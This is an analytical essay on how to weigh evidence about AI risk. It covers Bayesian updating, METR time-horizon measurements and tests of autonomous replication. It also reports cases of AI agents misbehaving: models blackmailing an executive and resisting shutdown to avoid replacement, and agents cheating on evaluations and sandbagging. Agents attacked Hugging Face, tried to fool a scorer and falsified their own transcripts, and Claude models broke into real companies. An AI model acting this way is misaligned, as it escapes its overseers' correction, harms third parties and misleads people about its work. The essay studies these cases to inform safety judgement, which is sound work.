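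These results concern people who follow Bayes' theorem perfectly. *Rational Polarization* rejects one of the theorem's usual consequences, that a rational person's present opinion must match her estimate of her future rational opinion. If this is right, some people who can predict which way their opinions will drift are not making a mistake. But if someone judging AI knows in advance that every result will push her the same way, that is still a useful warning sign.

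### What distorts the ratio

In practice, an observer has to estimate figures like 0.6 and 0.2 herself, and several features of AI research can make her estimates badly wrong.

Training can make a model with no lasting goals behave as if it had them. Language models learn from stories and diaries full of people who want things, and developers then reward them for sounding like determined, capable workers. Suppose this training raises the probability of hidden copying from 0.2 to 0.4 if the claim is false, while the probability if it is true stays at 0.6. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and an observer who started at 50% should move to 60% instead of 75%.

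Weak elicitation instead makes a negative result less informative. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. An agent that can't find the command for copying files won't keep copies, whatever its goals. Suppose a clumsy test lowers the chances of seeing hidden copying to 0.15 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The ratio for seeing it is still 3, but not seeing it moves the undecided observer only from 50% to 47%. Elicitation matters even more for claims about autonomous competence, because a low score may reflect how little effort the testers made.

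A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. If almost every model behaves well when it notices a test, passing tells an observer little. Suppose the chance of hidden copying in an obvious test is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.001 if it is false. A pass leaves the undecided observer at 49.8%, but a failure takes her to 91%. She can consistently change her mind very little after a pass and a lot after a failure, as long as she expects failures to be rare. The 91% would be too high if models also play along with tests that seem to invite bad behaviour, since failures would then be more common among systems without goals.

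Selective publication can remove nearly all the value of a result. If researchers run ten independent tests and announce only that at least one showed hidden copying, the probability of such an announcement is almost 100% if the claim is true, but still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if it is false. The ratio is about 1.12, so the undecided observer should move from 50% to 53%. If she knew that the other nine tests showed nothing, she should drop to less than 1%. A company that publishes only its most reassuring test creates the same problem in reverse. An observer therefore needs to know how many tests were run and who decided which ones to report.

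Observers who explain a test result only after seeing it can make any result look like a success for their theory. Before the test, the probabilities they give to hidden copying and to no hidden copying must add up to 1. Afterwards, they may be tempted to say their theory made the actual result 90% likely, even if they would have said the same about the opposite result. Writing the probabilities down before the test prevents much of this. Carlsmith complains that some people who expect sudden disaster make no confident predictions about anything before it, except the ones they later want credit for. If two theories both predict that AI will look harmless for years, harmless years give no reason to prefer either.

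The figure of 0.2 also combines several explanations. The agent may have been confused, may have imitated a story, or may have followed an instruction elsewhere in its prompt, and hidden copying is more probable under some of these explanations than others. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* concludes that the method is sound but requires constant attention to its assumptions. For AI, this usually means spending more time working out what could produce the behaviour in a system without goals than doing the arithmetic.

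### What one number leaves out

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is a poor way to express ignorance. He imagines someone who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If she assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But she knows only that between one and four of the six sides have stars. Lohn calls the share she is sure of, 1/6, Belief, and the share she can't rule out, 4/6, Plausibility.

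He then shows that people with very different amounts of evidence can arrive at the same probability. One expert might have a lot of evidence, with 25% pointing to catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have almost none, with 0.1% pointing to catastrophe, 0.3% against and the remaining 99.6% unknown. Both could report a probability of 25%, because each has three times as much evidence against catastrophe as for it. The well-informed expert's Plausibility is also 25%, but the other's is 99.7%.

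A defender of ordinary probability could reply that an observer's ignorance is reflected in how much she expects her estimate to change. Someone who says 50% after studying the question for years should expect the next experiment to change her estimate little, while someone who says 50% because she knows nothing may soon move to 10% or 90%. That is a fair reply, but the number alone doesn't show which kind of 50% it is. Lohn's advice, which doesn't depend on who is right, is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that a risk will occur and, separately, that it won't.

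People can also take made-up numbers too seriously. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10⁵⁰, and then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Formally, this is an enormous update, but she was really making up very small numbers. He also advises people not to defend an old estimate just to be consistent. If the sceptic decides that her 2% was careless, she should replace it, even without new evidence.

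### Acting before being convinced

An observer can have good reason to prepare for a claim being true without believing it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to isolate its agents so that they can't send files outside its network. Isolation costs $1 million. If the claim about persistent goals is true, agents without isolation will do $50 million of damage on average, and isolation will prevent 80% of it. For simplicity, assume isolation prevents no damage if the claim is false.

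If the claim has probability p, isolation saves p × $40 million on average. It is worth its cost when p is above 1/40, or 2.5%. At 2%, the sceptic would expect to save only $0.8 million, so she should decline. After one observation of hidden copying, her probability rises to about 6% and she would expect to save $2.3 million. She should then isolate the agents, although she still thinks there is a 94% chance that they have no persistent goals.

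More expensive measures need more evidence. If the company could not isolate its agents, it would have to choose between selling the product as it is and cancelling it. Cancelling might cost $30 million and prevent all $50 million of damage, so it would be worthwhile only above a probability of 60%. The undecided observer would reach 60% after one observation, while the sceptic would still be well below it after three independent ones. If isolation is possible, though, both observers can agree on it after one observation. Neither would then have reason to cancel the product, because isolation leaves at most $10 million of expected damage, less than the $30 million cost of cancelling.

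*Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* makes a similar point about a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. She warns him against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe, and he takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. He decides that she is always wrong, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor thought that some dose would kill him, though she never said which, and that each increase was risky enough to justify waiting for better information. The comparison suits AI only if the danger grows with capability, as the risk of poisoning grows with the dose. If it doesn't, repeated warnings deserve less and less attention.

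The calculation can also justify too much. If the possible loss is human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any expense. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that governments have to set priorities and notes that they don't worry much about alien invasions. It also accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk might come too late.

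The objection is strongest where the loss is enormous and the threshold tiny, because nobody can confidently say whether the true probability is above or below one in a million. It is much weaker against a measure like isolation, where the company only needs a reason to think the probability is above or below 2.5%. If its honest estimate ranges from 1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle whether to isolate, and the company could look for a cheaper precaution or a test whose result would move the estimate clearly above or below 2.5%.

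## How long and how reliably can AI systems now work alone?

Observers have to guess at most of the probabilities that bear on AI systems' goals, but they have measurements of how well these systems work alone. In the best-known measurements, from METR, the best systems in 2023 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, succeeding about half the time. By early 2026, they could complete tasks that take 12 hours or more at the same success rate. Their performance looks much weaker on real research work at AI companies, especially if they must succeed 80% of the time. One critic estimates that, at that success rate, they can handle only research tasks that take a person about 15 minutes.

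### What a time horizon measures

METR chose to measure AI agents by task length because their abilities were uneven in early 2025. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often had the knowledge and skill for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together, and they couldn't reliably do the work of a remote assistant.

To measure task length, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Every task is self-contained and has an answer that a program can mark.

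METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest. An agent attempts every task six times, reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where p is the agent's probability of success and t is the length of the task for a human. The 50% time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. A larger β means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer.

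If h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. If the curve still held for very short tasks, the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. A 99% time horizon would help someone decide whether to let an agent run payroll unsupervised, but METR doesn't publish one because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

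A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on GPT-5 for some quite long jobs. Finally, 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one.

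### From minutes to a working day and beyond

METR (2026) re-estimated its figures in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. Its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from "nearly five hours", the figure Anthropic cited that February, to a little over five.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
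| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the reliable range |

The values up to Opus 4.5 predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, a small change compared with the intervals.

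The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the newer tasks, METR got a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows nearly fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

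Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks and the software that runs them shortened it to 131 days, mainly because GPT-4's estimate fell and GPT-5's rose. Neither version showed any sign of a slowdown through 2025.

Forecasts that assumed steady growth were soon too low. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.

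### Why the numbers blur above 16 hours

To find an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the agent to fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. When an agent passes nearly everything, its measured horizon depends on a handful of tasks whose length is uncertain. For this reason, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the lower end, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Two equally capable models could have reported horizons of 20 and 60 hours.

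Cheating makes time horizons much harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with its standard agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if it counted them as successes.

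The lower figure is the better guide to autonomous competence, because a system that cheats hasn't done the task. It may still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. METR also thinks that the instructions in its agent program can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure partly depends on how the evaluators worded them.

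Time horizons depend on the kind of task measured, so a claim like "AI can do a 12-hour task" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, four times METR's. Its doubling time is close to five months, well within the range of METR's figures. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

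Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Getting from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early gains less impressive than they look on METR's chart, and the gains of 2025 more impressive.

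METR responded to the shortage of long tasks with an update in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

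### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents working alone succeeded at the company's own research tasks. In October, they succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

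These are real jobs that OpenAI wanted done, so they are better evidence about useful work than any benchmark. However, OpenAI is measuring its own product, and people may give agents different tasks as the agents improve. The success rate will understate progress if researchers start to hand over harder problems, and overstate it if they learn which requests to avoid.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that such data contradict the usual reading of METR's chart. He estimates that at 80% reliability, AI can handle real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 41 and 33 times as great, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June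 and October than those extrapolations predict.

A good part of that gap comes from the people METR timed. A two-hour task on its scale is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If so, the remaining gap of three or four times would come from everything that makes real work messier than a test, such as vague instructions, unfamiliar code and other people. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam also compares the companies' data with extrapolations to newer models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

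His claim about slow progress is harder to reconcile with the results on OpenAI's longer tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. On the simple curve with β = 1, the horizon grows by the same factor as the odds, so it would also have nearly tripled in seven months, about the pace METR measured for models since 2023. This calculation is rough, and Naam's figures cover a different period and a stricter success rate. Both his claim and this estimate could be right if agents learned to do many jobs they used to fail while still making careless mistakes on short ones. Such an agent would be very useful to a researcher who checks its work, but a poor choice for work that nobody checks.

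Anthropic's case shows how much AI can speed up research without working alone. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that people remained in control and that much of the gain came from using models as research assistants. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

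Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast, unless most of the extra work went into less important tasks. Outsiders can't investigate this discrepancy very far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

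### Work that a program can't mark

Developers can train a model on programming or mathematics by rewarding it whenever a program confirms that its answer is right. This is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. As one would expect, agents are weaker at this kind of work.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argues that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

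Kirgis and colleagues found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of work on a question they have already answered. But METR's judgement tasks would lead us to expect this pattern, in which an agent can build an experiment and still not produce research that an expert would accept.

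Low scores on difficult new benchmarks are weaker evidence. The GDPx benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12%. They designed the test to challenge the strongest systems and left out industries such as insurance and real estate. An observer can conclude that agents still fail at plenty of valuable expert work, but not that they fail at 88% of what professionals do.

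An agent that works alone also has to report accurately on what it did, because its report may be all the user reads of a day's work. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), two models released in November were both more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported their work. A horizon based on whether the final answer passes a test doesn't measure this, so two agents could have the same horizon even if only one of them mentioned that it had skipped a step.

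The stronger of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi suspects that it held back on some biological tests because it noticed they were tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The results were mixed, and outside evaluators disagreed about whether the model had improved. If he is right, scores can be too low because a model holds back as well as too high because it cheats, and longer tasks wouldn't solve either problem.

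### Could an agent keep itself running?

An agent capable of autonomous replication could obtain money and computers, copy itself onto those computers and keep running without human help. Its developer could then no longer stop it by closing an account. Whether AI can do this is a much narrower question than whether it can do a week of office work, but the answer could matter more.

In 2023, AI agents could do little reliably on their own. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 tasks relevant to self-replication, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

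Two years later, the UK's AI Security Institute tested newer models on separate parts of the problem. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues found that models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy a model's files out of a system with simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in only nine of the 20 groups. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

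The institute later reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the success rate on such component tasks had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. It cautioned that models which succeed in simplified tests might still fail under real conditions, where companies check identities, send bills and investigate strange activity.

The arithmetic partly supports that caution. Suppose replication has four stages (getting resources, taking the model's files, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation) and an agent has an independent 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four only 13% of the time. But if it could make 20 independent attempts, it would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk therefore also depends on whether people notice a failed attempt and stop the next one, which component tests don't measure.

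Those results are also old for this field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and Claude Mythos Preview's was at least 16 times as long. Newer models are probably better at renting a server. In documentation quoted by thezvi, the threats from GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI now wants to guard against include research agents running without authorisation, with opportunities to obtain passwords or model files. Listing this threat doesn't show that the model can carry it out. Even if a model could complete every stage of replication, that would show only that it is able to replicate, not whether it would ever try without being told to.

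## What have AI agents done that nobody asked for, and what does it show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had started the agents to test their hacking skills inside a sealed environment, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside it. So AI agents sometimes take serious actions that nobody asked for. Whether these were the kind of goal-driven agents that the power-seeking argument describes depends on why they took part in the attack.

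An agent might break rules because it is trying too hard to do its task, because training has given it a habit of chasing scores, or because it has a persistent goal of its own. We would expect different behavior in each case.

| Explanation | What the agent should do | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Overzealous pursuit of the task | Break rules to get the result its user wanted | Clear limits, or a task it can do within the rules |
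| A habit of chasing scores | Work on whatever decides its score, even by faking success | No longer rewarding cheating in training |
| A persistent goal of its own | Pursue the same aim in unrelated jobs, at the expense of task and score, and hide this from people | Possibly nothing short of removing the goal |

An agent that is zealous about its task and one that is chasing a score behave alike when the only way to raise the score is to do the task. An observer can tell them apart only in cases where the agent could raise the score without doing the task.

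### Blackmail in an invented company

Before 2026, most of the evidence came from experiments that deliberately put models under pressure. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), 16 models from several developers each managed the email of an invented company, usually with instructions to pursue a goal such as American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

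When Anthropic then removed both pressures, so that the company's plans fitted the model's goal and nobody threatened to replace it, blackmail almost disappeared. But some models still blackmailed the executive when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, even if the new model would have pursued the same goal. Commitment to the task doesn't explain that very well, since the work would have continued without them.

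Critics called the scenario contrived. A short set of emails put the affair and the deadline close together, as a thriller would, and the model had few other ways to save itself. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might have been continuing the plot. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and knew of no such case in real use. It replied that nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and that explicit instructions against this kind of behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. The experiment is good evidence that models can choose blackmail without being told to, but it provides very little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

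### Staying on to finish the maths

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes a simpler test by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. A model worked through a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it was told that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 resisted 79 times out of 100. When the researchers also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it resisted seven times.

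The prompt told the models both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and they could not do both. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models resisted shutdown because the prompt did not make clear which instruction took priority. When the researchers told the models that accepting shutdown came first, the models stopped resisting.

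Palisade responded by running more than 100,000 trials on 13 models with many versions of the prompt. Clearer instructions usually reduced resistance to shutdown, but one model still resisted in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models were also more likely to resist when told they would never run again. This is some evidence that they are averse to being shut down, but they could equally be imitating characters who don't want to die.

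*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) separates three claims that people might draw from these results: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems probably will unless developers intervene, and that some will do so when the result would be an existential catastrophe. The experiment supports the first claim but gives much weaker support to the third. The paper suggests that most of the results for the other 12 models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. A model that skips a shutdown to answer another maths problem seems more overeager to finish its task than rebellious.

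### When a model suspects a test

In some runs of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 wrote whether it was in a real situation or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If suspecting a test caused the difference, a model that recognises most tests will look much safer than it is.

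In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models to think through rules against covert actions, such as hiding or distorting information that matters to a task. OpenAI's o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common. The training probably made the models more honest, but by less than those two figures suggest, because part of the drop seems to have come from the models suspecting a test.

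Anthropic's September 2025 safety documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports the same problem. In about 13% of transcripts from automated audits, the model said it suspected it was being tested. Its behaviour got somewhat worse when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion.

Conduct in a real environment would seem to avoid this difficulty. In the summer of 2026, researchers got several examples of it by accident.

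### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI investigated, and invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to independently assess the agents' behaviour. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

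The behaviour had begun during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it couldn't reach them, which OpenAI hadn't intended. After trying for a long time, the agent attempted to get around the network controls. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared software service, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and started leaving their own.

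In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into a program by using a specified flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. In some tasks, the specified flaw can't be used to break in. Agents given these tasks searched for other ways to pass and discovered one another through the shared service. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

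Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They didn't submit it because they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. Instead, they set out to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some tried to tamper with their own records, and others looked for information about how the scorer worked, which they thought Hugging Face might have. METR found that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

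### What the agents wanted

The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, but they spent days on ways to appear to have used it. Eagerness to do the assigned task doesn't explain this well, because an agent devoted to the task would have kept trying that flaw or reported that it didn't work.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons:

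- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts;
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or passwords more generally;
- 21 wanted to help their peers.

For about 60 of them, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, and for about 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. METR therefore concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for understanding the attack, but much less for choosing between the explanations, because either motive would fit a system that chases scores.

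Agents plausibly learned this habit in training. When OpenAI later reviewed its training runs, it found two agents that had earned rewards by getting around restrictions. One was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. The other had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, which the website didn't allow, so it gave itself full control of the computer and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

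The behaviour also depended heavily on the task. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as any other task. If the agents had started with a lasting wish to break out, those with solvable tasks should have shown it too. They may have finished too early to find the board, but if they stopped once their tasks were solved, the wish was still weak.

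OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and surrounding program from its commercial products, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary results, attempts to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. We would expect such a drop if the attempts came from a habit that clear limits can restrain. But a model with a hidden goal might also behave better under those conditions if it thought people were watching more closely, so the drop is weaker evidence against a persistent goal than its size suggests.

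### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit simple score-seeking. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to run experiments that could ruin their own chances. A coordinating agent assigned others to recruit volunteers, usually agents with little time left. In one case, the organisers authorised an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", and the experiment went ahead.

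Many of the agents that volunteered had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they believed they had little to lose. But at least one still had a very large budget and hesitated before agreeing. Agents also gave away discoveries that could help only other agents, and METR didn't notice any agent free-riding on the shared work.

OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for cooperating through improvised channels too. Combined with the score-chasing habit, this would produce agents that try to get everyone a passing score. This explanation is reasonable, but METR did not investigate it.

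The volunteers are evidence against one version of the persistent-goal explanation, in which each agent wants above all to keep running. They are compatible with Bostrom's version, in which keeping the goal matters more than keeping any one copy running. However, the shared goal METR could identify, passing ExploitGym, came from the test.

Instrumental convergence occurred in a limited form. Agents collected passwords, computers and access to more systems because they expected these to be useful, often without knowing exactly how. One agent, which became an important coordinator of the attack, reasoned that it might find old records of its task and could "help broader ecosystem". A hard enough assignment can lead agents to gather resources even if they have no lasting goal of their own.

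### They knew it was out of bounds

In METR's transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One explained why it would carry on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." The transcripts therefore rule out ignorance, contrary to an early account of the attack in Fortune (2026), which said that the AI didn't know it was hacking. A Hugging Face employee who had helped to reconstruct the events said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

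A few agents did hold back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when a different agent vetoed this as social engineering. The agent that asked and the agent that vetoed were both using computers they had no right to use. METR concludes that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

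Between three and six transcripts show an agent actually considering whether to tell a human about the misconduct, but none of these agents did. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. We might expect an agent that was merely too eager to please its user to report a broken task or exposed passwords.

An agent with a persistent goal has reason to fear the people who could retrain it, so secrecy should be the easiest sign of such a goal to recognise. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data wanted to tamper with their transcripts, and about 7% falsified small parts of them in tests of the method. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automated scorer. They openly described their plans in their written reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could read. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid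 detection by humans, mostly at Hugging Face. For instance, one agent gave a malicious contribution an innocent description.

On this evidence, the best explanation is score-chasing, along with a habit of cooperation, but the evidence has limits. METR could not question the model behind about 95% of the attackers because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There was too much material for people to read, so METR used AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it did not carefully check the motives they tagged. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

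Nearly all of the 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer ran on the same model and read the same board, so they are not 97 independent pieces of evidence. METR's investigation stopped at 13 July, but agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems in the following week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits score-chasing and a persistent goal equally well.

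### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those tests, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company running the tests.

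Six runs are about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the other runs came across a real system Claude could reach, so we can't use this rate as the chance that Claude will attack one when it does.

The assignment was to break into other machines and find a flag, so zeal for the task is a natural explanation. The models differed mainly in what they did when there were signs that their targets were real:

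- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its imaginary target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, and it continued every time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of a staged environment.
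- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. Later it realised that the system was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped without being told to.

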